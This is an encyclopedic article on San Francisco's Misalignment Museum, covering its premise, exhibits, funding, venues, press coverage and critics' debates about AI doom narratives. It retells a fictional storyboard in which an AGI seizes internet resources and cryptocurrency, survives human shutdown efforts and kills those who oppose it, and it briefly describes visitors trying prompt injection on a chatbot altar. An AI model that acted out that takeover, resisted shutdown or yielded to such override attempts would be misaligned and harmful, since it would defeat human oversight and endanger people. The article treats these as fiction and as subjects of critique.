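# Media reception and criticism of San Francisco's Misalignment Museum

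## What is the Misalignment Museum, and who made it?

The Misalignment Museum is a small exhibition of art about artificial intelligence (AI) that opened in March 2023 in a building in San Francisco's Mission District. Its founder and curator, Audrey Kim, had worked at Google and at the self-driving car company Cruise. Kim wanted to give people outside the technology industry something they could see and touch while engineers argued over how dangerous AI might become. The museum presents itself as a memorial from the future, built by an AI that regrets killing most of humanity. Within three weeks of the opening, local news sites, the American business channel CNBC and the French news agency AFP had covered it. The exhibition later moved to a plaza beside the Golden State Warriors' basketball arena.

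### The premise and the storyboard

The words "Sorry for killing most of humanity" appeared at the entrance in a caption large enough to read from the street. On a nearby monitor, software added a description of whoever stood in front of it. In *At San Francisco expo, AI 'sorry' for destroying humanity*, a report for AFP, Jammot (2023) recorded an apology to a "person with smile cap and mustache." Kim told Jammot that the exhibition is set after an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has destroyed most of humanity. The AGI then realizes that this was bad and builds a memorial to its victims.

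A 2022 storyboard lays out the plot in 19 steps. It opens with the apology, then turns to who is to blame. Someone describes the danger early, "heroes" try to reduce the risk by warning others, and for-profit companies ignore the warnings. The public doesn't understand, and politicians don't act fast enough. In step 6 a company accidentally makes an AGI, and in step 7 comes the "intelligence explosion," when a system improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. The AGI hacks most of the resources on the internet, takes cryptocurrency, and uses what it has gained to become smarter.

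From step 10, the storyboard describes a war. People shut down computers to stop the AGI and suffer because most of their infrastructure goes down too. The AGI survives in remote and heavily secured sites, seizes more computing power with robots, weapons and cars, and kills the people who oppose it. It then decides that every human is a threat and tries to kill them all, but some survive in remote places. By step 17, the AGI has become so intelligent that it sees the killing as unethical, now that the survivors can no longer threaten it. It improves their lives and, in step 19, founds the museum to apologize to them and educate them.

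Kim told reporters a shorter story. In the version that Mission Local, a San Francisco neighborhood news site, printed after the opening, the AI still takes over most of the globe to get more computing power, and still repents. That version and Jammot's summary both leave out the negligent companies and slow politicians. CNBC's report, carried by NBC New York, did mention the heroes, saying that some of the works celebrated the people who had warned early.

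### AGI, misalignment and the paperclip maximizer

AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but the term has no agreed definition, and reporters covering the museum used it differently. Jammot's article defines it as AI that can do whatever a person can do. NBC New York's article describes an AI that improves itself faster than people could improve it, until it has practically unlimited brainpower. The second definition is far more demanding, because a machine could match people at every task without setting off runaway growth. The storyboard shows the invention of the AGI and the explosion as separate steps.

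Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Mission Local explained the museum's name slightly differently, saying it refers to an AGI with an underdeveloped "knowledge and acceptance of ethics." A machine might have the knowledge without the acceptance, understanding exactly what people consider right but still working toward something else. The best-known illustration of misalignment depends on that possibility.

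The illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. USA Art News quotes the original passage, in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary," such as making paper clips, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. In this scenario, programmers tell a very capable AI to make as many paper clips as possible and give it no other goal. It improves itself and gathers resources without being asked, because a smarter machine with more material can make more clips. It kills people because they might switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer clips, and because the atoms in their bodies could become clips. It then turns the rest of the earth into clips and clip factories, and continues into space. The machine does this without hating anyone or malfunctioning, because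 it is following instructions that left out nearly everything its programmers cared about.

The sculpture "Paperclip Embrace" shows the end of that process, when people have themselves become paper clips. The Pier Group, artists known for monumental work at the Burning Man festival, built its two embracing human figures from concrete and about 15,000 paper clips. It is a smaller successor to the group's 72-foot "Embrace," which burned at the festival in 2014. The artists gave the hands extra fingers as a joke about AI image generators, which then had trouble drawing hands. Visitors could take home a free paper clip from the library desk, according to the city guide Secret San Francisco.

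Kim did not present the story as a forecast. "I think it's highly unlikely that AI will extract my atoms," the curator told Mission Local, but said the technology could do a great deal of damage in other ways. Kim worried more about an AGI without a "control valve." The museum's plot departs from Bostrom's at the end. A true paperclip maximizer would never apologize, because remorse would not help it make paper clips. The storyboard therefore depends on the machine's goals changing as it grows more intelligent, which some early readers found far-fetched.

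### Two floors of exhibits

Kim put the darker works on the lower floor and the more hopeful ones above. A neon sign with Dante's inscription over the gates of hell, "Abandon all hope ye who enter here," marked the way down. The lower floor had a painting from the film *The Matrix Resurrections* and a deepfake of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Jammot describes a machine there that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write spiteful poems about humanity, in cursive and laid out as pictures. The upper floor had an interactive version of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* and a piano that played music derived from the activity of a bacterial colony.

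Neil Mendoza's "Spambots" became the museum's most durable attraction. Cans of Spam with small mechanical arms each press a few keys of a keyboard, and together they type a pig-themed variation on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The text comes from a language model that Mendoza fine-tuned on an altered copy of the novel. According to the exhibition notes, quoted in USA Art News, the pun has a serious point, which is that people increasingly use AI to produce spam.

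"The Infinite Conversation," by Giacomo Miceli, is an endless simulated dialogue between the filmmaker Werner Herzog and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Software generates both the words and the voices from public recordings. Miceli said he wanted to show how easily anyone can now synthesize a real person's voice.

At "Church of GPT," visitors kneel at an altar with two electric candles and speak. Google's speech-detection software picks up the question, GPT-3 generates a reply, and a booming artificial voice delivers it in the character of a god worshipped in a future dystopia. CNBC's reporter knelt and asked the god what to call it. Two people behind the reporter immediately tried "prompt injection," which means telling a chatbot to ignore its original instructions, but failed to break the character. Niche Museums' *Misalignment Museum* (2023), based on a visit in April, advises readers to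 order the god to talk like a pirate.

The museum's bathtub full of pasta refers to a 2021 blog post about a hypothetical AI that could carry out scientific research by itself, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement," or PASTA. CNBC's reporter cited the bathtub as an example of how closed the discussion of AI safety can look to outsiders, though other visitors that day got the joke.

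The exhibition was broader than its tagline. "Spambots" and "The Infinite Conversation" deal with things AI could already do in 2023, and neither depends on superintelligence or human extinction.

### Audrey Kim and the museum's purpose

Kim traced the project to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Kim told Jammot that self-driving cars were an "incredible" technology that might prevent accidents caused by human error but brought their own risks, and weighing the two led to an interest in AI safety. By the time the museum opened, Kim worked for Eurypheus, an art production group that also had a piece in the show. The Korea Daily's *Korean-American woman opens museum to explore the dark side of AI* reports that engineers from OpenAI and Meta helped with the preparations, so the museum had contacts at the companies whose technology it warned about.

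Kim, the curator, told CNBC that the museum was meant to give people a place to reflect on a debate that engineers had mostly held among themselves, not "to dictate an opinion about the topic." Kim hoped that people who build AI would think harder about its consequences, and that other visitors would pay more attention to matters such as digital privacy. On its website, the museum did take a mild position, that AI is worth having but needs rules. In the passages that Secret San Francisco quotes, it called for "safeguards against misaligned goals" and an "appropriate regulatory environment," and looked forward to a "hopeful, vibrant future."

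### Who paid

An anonymous donor paid for most of the first run. The early reports do not identify the donor, which makes it harder to judge how independent the museum was. Mission Local reported that the venture capital firm Factorial Funds committed another $250,000 on the night of the grand opening. This covered a tenth of the $2.5 million Kim was then hoping to raise by May 1 for a larger, permanent home.

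The campaign seems to have fallen short. When the first run ended in May 2023, the nonprofit behind the museum was still looking for money to reopen to the public, according to USA Art News. The Korea Daily reported that the exhibition had become permanent because of a good public response and sponsorship from the building's owner. That was wrong or at best premature, since the museum's next public location was across town.

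### Venues, dates and present status

Sources give different dates for the museum's opening. Mission Local describes a grand opening on the evening of Friday, March 3, 2023, for which 100 tickets had sold out within two days. According to an AFP photo caption, the museum opened to the public on March 9. The dates could both be right if the first was a ticketed party and the second, a Thursday, was the start of regular hours, which ran from Thursday to Saturday.

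Accounts also differ on how long the preparation took. Mission Local says that Kim curated the show over four months. Kim told Jammot in early March that the project had begun five months before, and the May article on USA Art News puts the start about seven months earlier. The last two both point to October 2022, and four months of curating could easily have followed a month of planning. That would mean the project began shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Kim had not set out to respond to ChatGPT, but the chatbot had made AI a common topic of conversation by the time the show opened.

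The first run, at 201 Guerrero Street, lasted until May 1, 2023. Selected pieces then went on private display at Salesforce Tower. In August the museum held a fundraiser with a DJ set by the musician Grimes, who had contributed an AI-generated picture to the first show. The next day, Chase Center, the Warriors' arena, announced a new run from September 21 at Thrive City, the plaza around the building, in *Thrive City Announces Misalignment Museum Grand Opening* (2023). The announcement promoted a family- and pet-friendly installation about AI's "power for both destruction and good" and left out the extinction story. Entry was free, and the organizers at first planned to stay only until November 19, according to their event listing in Funcheap's *SF's AI-Themed "Misalignment Museum" Opening at Thrive City (Sept. 21-Nov. 19)*.

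A year after that date, the Spam cans were still typing beside the arena. The New York Times' *Stand-Up, Drama and Spambots*, a report on artists who take AI as their subject, opens with them and calls the place the Misalignment A.I. Museum. RealClearBooks' *The Creative World Takes On A.I* (2024) linked to the report on November 14, 2024. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it the following January as *Creative world takes on AI* (2025), so the later date doesn't show whether the museum was open then.

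As of December 2026, the museum appears to have no space open to the public. Its last documented opening was the weekend of February 14 to 16, 2025, when it hosted a free play area built around Nex Playground, a game system controlled by body movement. The venue's page, Chase Center's *Misalignment Museum*, announces a closure from February 17 and new opening dates in March. By September 2025, Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* was referring to the museum's temporary space in the past tense. Directory entries are unreliable because some still list the Chase Center address.

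The organization may have continued after its premises closed. Around August 2026, Austin Chen of Mox, a co-working and events space in San Francisco, commented on *Increasing public awareness of AI risks and benefits through in-person, interactive experiences*, a Manifund funding appeal for a separate AI safety museum in Berlin. Chen would be glad to have such an exhibit at Mox too, and thought Mox was already talking with the Misalignment Museum about hosting it.

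## How did news and arts outlets cover it?

Most reporters treated the museum as a curiosity and got most of their information from its curator, Audrey Kim. Mission Local, AFP and CNBC all interviewed her in March 2023, and none of them quoted anyone who objected to the museum. Other outlets then copied or rewrote the AFP and CNBC reports. Coverage was heaviest in the first three weeks, when the apology for killing most of humanity gave editors an easy headline. Later articles were fewer, and their writers treated the museum more as an example of art about AI than as a warning.

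### Local outlets

Mission Local published its article on the weekend of the opening party and drew on more sources than AFP or CNBC. Its reporter spoke to Kim, three visitors and Hillary Clark, one of the artists behind "Paperclip Embrace." Neal Grantham, who works in tech, was enjoying ChatGPT and felt fine about AI for now, but added, "Ask me in five years." Another tech employee, who gave only the name Tatiana, feared devastating consequences and said, half joking, that "our species is just the incubator for the next intelligence." Paul McKellar, who has a master's degree in computer engineering, thought worrying was reasonable but hard, "because it's very far away."

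These people disagreed about AI, but not about the museum. McKellar came closest to skepticism, but he questioned how soon the danger might arrive, not whether an exhibition should dramatize it. Clark hardly discussed danger and described image generators as a powerful tool that artists were only starting to explore. All three visitors worked in technology or had trained for it, although Kim wanted the show to reach people from all walks of life. Their similar backgrounds may only reflect who bought tickets to the party.

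In the comments, readers raised a more immediate worry about jobs, which nobody in the article had mentioned. One, who had already lost parts of their job to a bot, expected AI to take "my job and many others" and wondered how customers and patients would feel about talking to machines. Another replied with a parody of a caller repeatedly asking an automated phone line for a representative.

SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, followed on March 20 with Stephen Council's *In an eerie tech moment, SF's Misalignment Museum is a warning from the future*. Christina Campodonico's article for the San Francisco Standard, another local site, came out on September 20, a day before the museum reopened beside the arena. Niche Museums, which links to both articles, lists the Standard's as *Deepfakes, Chatbots and AI: San Francisco Museum Asks the Hairy Questions*. Six months after SFGATE's headline about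 a warning from the future, the Standard's named technology that readers could already use.

City guides and event listings also publicized the museum, but these formats leave little room for criticism. Secret San Francisco told readers that the museum was "turning heads" and relied on the museum's website to describe its purpose. The organizers themselves wrote the Funcheap listing for the September run, which described the art as "some funny, some terrifying, some neither, some both." No article from the San Francisco Chronicle, the city's main daily newspaper, was found, though the paper may have published one.

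### One AFP report, many versions

Jammot's March 12 report for AFP was republished more widely than any other account. Other outlets pay to use AFP's articles, so one interview can appear in newspapers on several continents. The agency's photographer photographed Kim with the works on March 8, the day before the public opening.

Jammot interviewed only Kim. The only other person quoted is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that AGI, done right, could "elevate humanity." The report therefore includes a worried curator and an optimistic executive, but nobody who doubted that AGI was coming or thought other problems with AI were more pressing. Jammot did add some skepticism in passing, describing AGI as "even more nebulous" than the AI in everyday apps and mentioning the hype around chatbots.

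The first of the report's two parts covers the apology, the definition of AGI and the startups racing to build it. The second covers the paperclip story, Kim's years at Cruise and Kim's reasons for putting on the show. Kim wanted people to think about the dangers of moving too quickly, and said that discussion of AI safety had mainly taken place in "pretty niche intellectual tech circles on Twitter," where most of the public could not easily follow it.

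The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed little more than the first part of the story. Its version, *At San Francisco expo, AI says 'sorry' for destroying humanity* (2023), stops at the startups "hot on the trail of the AGI holy grail." It includes the joke apology and the race to develop AGI, but doesn't explain why anyone would build such a museum. In Malaysia, The Star's *At San Francisco exhibition, AI 'sorry' for destroying humanity* kept almost everything, including Kim's astonishment that after five months many of the technologies on show "already seem almost primitive."

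The Jakarta Post, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the popular science site ScienceAlert also ran Jammot's report. Space War, a military news site, filed it under robots, near items on missile defense and drones.

Some editors changed the text as well as cutting it. In the United Arab Emirates, Al Jundi's *Sorry for killing most of humanity* kept the apology in the entrance monitor's greeting but cut the description of the visitor. This makes a work that responds to each person seem like a fixed sign.

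Euronews' *'Sorry for killing most of humanity'*, which credits AFP, dropped Altman, the paper clips and Cruise but kept the passage on deepfakes. The cuts left a reference to "this first display" in an article that had not mentioned any display. They also removed Kim's description of the specialist conversations on Twitter as "very important," so the curator seems only to be complaining about them. *AI apologizes for 'killing most of humanity' in apocalypse exhibit*, from the technology site TweakTown, has its own introduction but uses the same quotations from Kim as AFP.

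In all, at least nine outlets in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere relied on a single conversation with the curator. Their coverage adds almost nothing to what Jammot found out. It shows that the story spread widely, but not that nine newsrooms looked at the museum and judged it worth covering.

Mission Local and CNBC both reported that Kim, the museum's curator, did not expect the paperclip scenario to happen. Jammot's AFP report omits these doubts, perhaps because Kim did not repeat them, and the outlets that copied the report omitted them too. In the AFP version, Kim explains that the machine could optimize itself "to the point of destroying all of humanity" but does not say how likely that is.

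### CNBC's portrait of a subculture

CNBC published Kif Leswing's *In San Francisco, some people wonder when AI will kill us all* on March 20, and NBC New York and NBC Washington also carried it. Leswing opens by reporting that Kim is "pretty sure" no powerful robot will harvest her body for resources, then adds that she still takes the possibility seriously.

Leswing was more interested in who believed the scenario and where they had got it than in whether it was plausible. Leswing traces the museum's ideas to three groups long established around San Francisco. Rationalists try to improve how people reason and have spent years discussing the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, often over very long periods, and overlap heavily with the rationalists. The third group is the art scene around Burning Man, which the makers of the paperclip sculpture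 came from.

Leswing found direct evidence for this account in the exhibits. An artist's statement on display credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the message board Less Wrong, with having "developed and popularized our ideas" of AGI and misalignment. The makers of "Church of GPT" belonged to the city's hacker houses, where people live together to spend more time building AI applications. Grimes, a contributor, had recently appeared in a selfie with Yudkowsky and Altman.

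Leswing then connected these circles to the funding behind AI. OpenAI, which had $10 billion in funding from Microsoft, was headquartered about a mile from the museum. A month earlier, Altman had published an essay on planning for AGI in which he thanked the chief executive of Airbnb and the president of Microsoft for their help. Ideas that might have looked like late-night student talk were therefore circulating among people who could act on them. Leswing concluded that San Francisco was shaping the debate about AI through its culture as well as the technology through its companies.

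Leswing's report is the most informative of the early ones because it explains why a museum with this premise opened in San Francisco. Jammot mentions Bostrom's thought experiment but not the movements that spread it. Leswing keeps some distance from those movements, writing that rationalists "claim" to reason from first principles and that misalignment could turn out badly, "the theory goes." But Leswing does not ask anyone outside the movements about the theory.

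Apart from Kim, Leswing interviewed only one of the artists behind "Paperclip Embrace," whom the CNBC story names as Hillary Schultz. Mission Local and USA Art News give the name as Hillary Clark. USA Art News also lists Matthew Schultz as a member of the group, so CNBC may have combined the two names.

### Retellings and reports of other coverage

A day after CNBC's story, the conservative site Hot Air published a sarcastic version by Jazz Shaw, titled *San Franciscans ask when AI will kill us all*. Leswing had written only that "some people wonder," but Hot Air's title attributes the question to San Franciscans in general. Shaw did no interviews and took Kim's words from CNBC. The Hot Air version omits the rationalists, the effective altruists and Burning Man, and keeps the apology, the paper clips and the jokes.

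Shaw aimed the jokes at "our tech overlords," who promise an end to hunger and work, and at Californians. Shaw added a scenario in which someone asks an AI how to stop global warming, supposedly one of the first things a Californian would ask, and the AI decides to eliminate the humans who cause it. Shaw then pointed out that people were already arming robots and asked, "What could possibly go wrong?" Shaw mocked the people having the debate but did not reject their fear. Shaw did not criticize the museum's art or its value to the public, so the post is weak evidence of hostility to the museum. Shaw also wrote that the exhibition dealt only with AGI, which was not true of "Spambots" or "The Infinite Conversation."

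The Korea Daily instead presented Kim as a Korean American founder who had attracted major media. Its profile has a more alarmed tone than CNBC's story and leaves out Kim's doubts about the paperclip scenario. It quotes Kim, from interviews with CNBC and Fox News, as saying that AI can free people from "toil and hunger" if it serves them but could bring calamity if it refuses to cooperate. CNBC's story has a very similar passage, in which an aligned AI could mean "the end of hunger or work," but those words are Leswing's summary of the theory. The line can't safely be attributed to Kim, because either Kim said something close to it to Fox or The Korea Daily turned Leswing's paraphrase into a quotation.

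The same profile is the only evidence that the BBC and Fox covered the museum. It lists both outlets but gives no further evidence for Fox. For the BBC, it includes a photo from Kim's Facebook page, with a caption that describes Kim explaining the works "during an interview with BBC." This is evidence that an interview took place, but not that the BBC broadcast or published it. WIRED did publish an article on the opening.

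### From apocalypse to a subject for art

The art press began to describe the museum differently as soon as the first run ended. In May 2023, USA Art News ran an article with a headline calling the pop-up show "prophetic." The article is a repost from another publication and is missing several names, including the titles of artworks and the name of the outlet that interviewed Kim. Artnet News may have published the original, but the repost doesn't confirm this.

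The article never mentions the apology or the AI that killed most of humanity. It concentrates on who made the works and how, noting, for example, that "Spambots" runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. Kim is again the only interviewee, and most of the other explanations come from the exhibition notes, so the museum largely supplied the interpretation of its own art. The article points out that Kim's project predated ChatGPT, so "prophetic" seems to refer to timing, which is a much smaller claim than predicting a catastrophe.

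Reporters had once covered the museum as a strange event in itself. In November 2024, *Stand-Up, Drama and Spambots* in The New York Times included it among several examples of artists responding to AI, alongside theatrical work. An Eventbrite listing for Matthew Gasda's play *DOOMERS*, a boardroom drama about technology company leaders fighting over the pursuit of AGI, cites the feature to promote the production.

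Axios gave the Misalignment Museum even less space on September 10, 2025, in a report on an AI exhibition at the Exploratorium, San Francisco's hands-on science museum. It interviewed Eric Dimond, the Exploratorium's director of exhibits, who praised the Misalignment Museum's use of art, but it quoted nobody from the Misalignment Museum. It briefly described the Spam-can robots and other works, saying they "highlight the shortcomings of the technology." The word "shortcomings" suggests a product that doesn't work well enough, whereas the museum's original premise was Kim's story of an AI that is dangerous because it is extremely capable.

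The coverage could have changed in this way even if people feared AI as much as before. The March articles reported the opening of a museum with a striking slogan, while the Times and Axios were writing about wider subjects and had room for one or two memorable objects. Robots made from Spam cans are easier to describe in a sentence than misalignment. The museum's publicity had also become milder after the first run, and by February 2025 Chase Center was advertising the "Misalignment AI Museum" as the host of a "Family Fun Zone."

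## Did it inform the public about AI risk or promote the industry's own story?

The museum probably both informed the public about AI risk and promoted the industry's story, though there is little evidence for either. Nobody appears to have measured what visitors learned, and no critic appears to have publicly accused the museum of promoting AI companies. Its supporters could point to works that let people experience AI for themselves. The suspicion that it promoted the industry rests on its ties to technology companies and on a general argument that stories about AI catastrophe advertise AI. The museum's later publicity supports that suspicion more than the original show does.

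### The case for tangible art

Audrey Kim wanted the museum to make AI safety accessible, since most people could not easily follow engineers' debates about it. She told Mission Local that something tangible "can increase understanding and knowledge." In a CNBC interview carried by NBC New York, she added that people can't think critically about a technology without "a baseline of knowledge" of it. On this view, the museum had to teach people what AI was before they could judge how dangerous it might be.

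Some of the exhibits could inform the public about AI risk. At "Church of GPT," visitors could question a chatbot and try to make it drop its character. In "The Infinite Conversation," they could hear cloned voices of Werner Herzog and Slavoj Žižek say things that neither man had said. The gallery notes, as quoted by USA Art News, connected the work to "the importance of authoritative sources, breach of trust and gullibility." Hearing a convincing fake teaches visitors something about voice cloning that would be hard to convey in a written warning. Human extinction is harder to teach this way because visitors can't experience it in an exhibit. A sculpture made of paper clips can make the idea memorable, but visitors still need someone to explain it.

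People who already followed AI safety mostly welcomed the museum in online discussion of its storyboard. One reader, a longtime visual art enthusiast, thought that walking around a gallery encourages more open-minded reflection than reading a screen or a book. That reader had not seen the museum and asked to hear from anyone who had, so the comment is mainly an argument for galleries in general. Another reader, who thought the laboratories building AGI were behaving very unethically, valued cultural works that make this common knowledge. Kim never made so strong a claim in her interviews. If the museum did spread that message, it was bad publicity for the laboratories.

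A third reader suggested asking visitors questions at the end to find out whether the museum had made them more aware of the risk. There is no sign that the museum did. Chase Center wrote in its August 2023 announcement that people with "various tech and non-tech backgrounds" had enjoyed the first run, but the arena was promoting its new attraction and gave no figures. The Niche Museums (2023) review, which recommended the talking altar and a scale model of a sugar factory made of sugar, is good evidence that the show was fun.

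Measuring what visitors learned was a problem at the Misalignment Museum's first two locations, and it remains one for a planned AI safety museum in Berlin. On Manifund, the Berlin museum's organizers set a target of at least 500 visitors in person and 1,000 "high-value people" online. Those numbers would show how many people came but little about what they understood. The organizers list the risk that exhibits will fail to convey why the subject matters, and they propose a wall showing where experts disagree and why. Reporters described nothing like that wall at the Misalignment Museum, which presented the danger vividly but, as far as the coverage shows, left out the counterarguments.

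### References that outsiders could miss

The most direct press criticism came from CNBC, whose reporter found "dense, arcane references to obscure philosophy papers and blog posts." Kim wanted to open up a conversation that had been confined to specialists, but a bathtub of pasta that only readers of a particular blog post understand seems to work against that goal.

In making her general case for the museum, Kim told CNBC that art could "reach multiple levels of the conversation," which also answers the criticism. A visitor who misses the pasta joke may still enjoy the Spam cans, while an engineer gets both. The museum also borrowed from popular films. Two robot vacuums with brooms attached shuffled around the room, a reference to the *Fantasia* scene in which a lazy wizard enchants some brooms and can't make them stop. The scene conveys the main idea of misalignment without philosophy,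 since the brooms cause trouble by continuing to do what the wizard asked.

Other familiar references could mislead people. A bookshelf held VHS tapes of the *Terminator* films, in which machines are at war with humanity, and downstairs a language model wrote spiteful poems about people. The paperclip maximizer in Bostrom's thought experiment feels no spite. A visitor who recognized the films but missed the philosophy might leave thinking the danger is a machine that hates us, which is the misunderstanding the paperclip story should correct. Kim's reply therefore answers the complaint that outsiders would find nothing to enjoy, but it gives less reason to think they would learn the right lesson.

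### An AI that learns right from wrong

Early readers of the storyboard objected to step 17, in which the AGI becomes so intelligent that it realizes killing people was unethical. One reader thought this conflicted with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, whatever that goal is.

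Bostrom made the basic point in his 2003 discussion of paper clips, in a passage that USA Art News quotes: "Artificial intellects need not share our human motivational tendencies." A paperclip maximizer that becomes more intelligent finds better ways to make paper clips. It might also learn exactly what people consider wrong and use this knowledge to predict how they will resist, but the extra intelligence gives it no reason to care about right and wrong.

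The same reader also questioned moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is false, there may be no moral truth for a more intelligent machine to discover. Even if it is true, and a sufficiently intelligent AGI might discover that killing is wrong, step 17 also depends on the AGI acting on that discovery. A machine could know a moral fact without being motivated by it.

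A second reader doubted that the orthogonality thesis holds in practice and pointed out that philosophers have not agreed to reject moral realism, but still found step 17 far-fetched. The objection doesn't depend on accepting the thesis, because someone can believe that intelligence and good values tend to go together and still find it odd that an AGI would acquire those values only after killing most of humanity.

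The thesis doesn't make step 17 impossible. It allows an intelligent machine to have kind, cruel or pointless goals, and to change from one to another, but greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily cause the change. In the storyboard, the AGI also has a more practical reason to stop killing, because the survivors no longer threaten it. A machine that killed only to protect itself might well stop then without any change in its values, but that wouldn't explain why it goes on to improve the survivors' lives and build them a museum.

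This is a problem for public education as well as for the plot. If a machine becomes good once it is intelligent enough, one obvious way to make AI safe is to make it more intelligent. But people who worry about misalignment usually fear that a more capable machine with the wrong goal would do more damage. The museum's ending could therefore reassure visitors about the same danger its paperclip sculpture warns them about.

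Kim does not appear to have answered the objection, but she told Mission Local that "the future is not set" and was unsure whether such a chain of events could happen. That suggests she meant the story as a fable, in which the apology gives the machine a reason to address the visitor. The apology also comes too late for most of humanity, which limits how reassuring it is.

### Ties to the AI industry

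Another worry is that the museum helped the technology industry mythologize itself. In this myth, the industry's products are powerful enough to end the world, and the people who first saw the danger are heroes. The philosopher Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) discusses a related charge against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Journalists had accused longtermists of enriching themselves by indulging the "self-aggrandising, techno-utopian fantasies" of wealthy donors. Crary considers this charge correct but badly incomplete. She is not writing about the museum, but the charge is a reason to look at who supported the museum.

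The museum had many connections to the AI industry. An anonymous donor paid for most of the first run, and a venture capital firm promised more money. Two exhibits ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and Kim made the museum's logo with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen shared images of the art on Twitter, and the museum's account reposted praise from people who worked with AI at Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

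Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. An exhibition about AI can hardly avoid using AI, and in 2023 that often meant using OpenAI's models. Praise from a few employees isn't an endorsement by their companies, and Andreessen may have shared the pictures because they were striking. The reposts are slightly stronger evidence, because the museum chose to make them and evidently welcomed the industry's approval. The anonymous donation is hardest to judge, because the donor could have been an AI investor or someone who wanted AI companies to slow down, and nobody outside the project can tell which.

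The storyboard is the best evidence against the charge that the museum promoted the industry's own story. In it, for-profit companies ignore the warnings, and one of them accidentally sets off the catastrophe. A company that wanted a flattering story would be unlikely to portray itself as greedy and careless. But most of the public never saw this version. CNBC mentioned the heroes who gave the warnings but left out the companies that ignored them.

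The Exploratorium science museum handled the same problem more openly. The AI company Anthropic was the presenting sponsor of its temporary exhibition "Adventures in AI," which ran until September 14, 2025. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had no say in the curation. Visitors could try Anthropic's chatbot Claude beside ChatGPT, made by its main competitor, OpenAI. They could also type a question into an AI model and see how much clean water it took to produce the answer. Filing cabinets held empty folders labeled with information missing from AI models, such as the number of undocumented workers in dangerous conditions.

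The officials' assurance is not independent proof, and a curator might go easy on a sponsor without being asked. But the water display and the empty folders were unlikely choices for an advertisement. More importantly, the Exploratorium's visitors could know who the sponsor was and take that into account. The Misalignment Museum's visitors could not, because its donor was anonymous, even though the museum's story was much harsher about AI than anything Axios described at the Exploratorium.

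The two museums also had different aims. Eric Dimond, the Exploratorium's senior director of exhibits, wanted to show how AI works and start conversations without calling it good or bad. According to Axios, the Misalignment Museum "took a more concrete stance," but Dimond still thought its use of art was "actually really quite good." This is the only praise in the coverage from a professional at another museum, and Dimond did not say whether the Misalignment Museum's account of the risk was accurate.

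The museum's publicity after the first run looks more like ordinary promotion. Chase Center's 2023 announcement described an installation that "showcases the capabilities" of AI and mentioned AI-generated cocktails at the fundraiser. The mission statement that Chase Center printed with its advertisement for the 2025 play area is about preserving AI technology and exploring it as an artistic medium, and mentions neither AGI nor the danger of misalignment. A venue has obvious reasons to advertise a cheerful family attraction, and the exhibits themselves may have changed less than the publicity did. Even so, this material presents AI as something to enjoy and doesn't mention extinction.

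### Does the doom-hype argument apply?

No AI ethics commentator or art critic appears to have published a criticism of this museum, but several have criticized the wider talk of AI catastrophe. Among the best known are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote an article for Scientific American in August 2023 titled *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI as an existential threat. Sanders is a longtime critic of large corporations, so clearly not everyone spreading these warnings is trying to help the industry.

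In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the Belgrade artist and scholar Grba (2025) explains how warnings about AI risk might help the industry. Leading AI companies warn about the dangers of AGI, then argue that only companies with strong internal controls, such as themselves, should have a license to build it. The warning makes them look responsible, and the license would protect their position. Their work stays largely secret, so outsiders can't check how safe it is. Grba thinks a company's warning about its own unsafe product should instead make people question its motives and competence. In Grba's view, talk of existential risk can serve the industry "intentionally or coincidentally," so the museum could do so despite Kim's good intentions.

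The part about licenses doesn't fit the museum well. Its website called for safeguards and appropriate regulation, but the published passages don't propose limiting AGI to a few companies. The storyboard suggests the opposite, since it shows a company that could not be trusted with the technology.

Grba also argues that the case for superintelligence is weak because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence. In Grba's account, Bostrom describes what a superintelligent machine might do but never explains how it would come to exist. The storyboard likewise doesn't explain how the company comes to make its AGI.

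AI systems have become far more capable since the museum opened. That weakens the charge that the museum exaggerated what AI could become, but it doesn't show that an AI would seize computers or kill the people who tried to stop it.

Critics also fear that stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms. This worry exists within the museum profession too. The American Alliance of Museums' *A Letter from the Frontlines of the AI-pocalypse* (2026) is a scenario about the bursting of an AI financial bubble. The writer chose not to include a machine that tries to kill everyone, considering such stories either implausible or so remote that they "could distract us from the actual challenges we face right now."

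The charge that the museum promoted the industry's own story applies more to its slogan than to its contents. Voice cloning and AI-generated spam were real problems in 2023, and the museum had a prominent work on each. Kim also wanted visitors to think about digital privacy. But "Sorry for killing most of humanity" appeared at the entrance and in many headlines, and the shorter versions of the AFP story included little else. Grba blames sensational media coverage for spreading speculation about AI, and the museum made such coverage easy to write. Reporters described no exhibit about bias or AI's environmental impact, both of which the Exploratorium covered.

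Some of this criticism allows for a museum like Kim's. Grba accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thinking about people and politics, if audiences are cautious and don't mistake it for a forecast. A memorial built by a remorseful machine is plainly fiction, but its happy ending is more open to criticism. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which the world is broken and technology will fix it. In the museum's storyboard, technology also causes the damage, as the AGI kills most of humanity before improving the survivors' lives.

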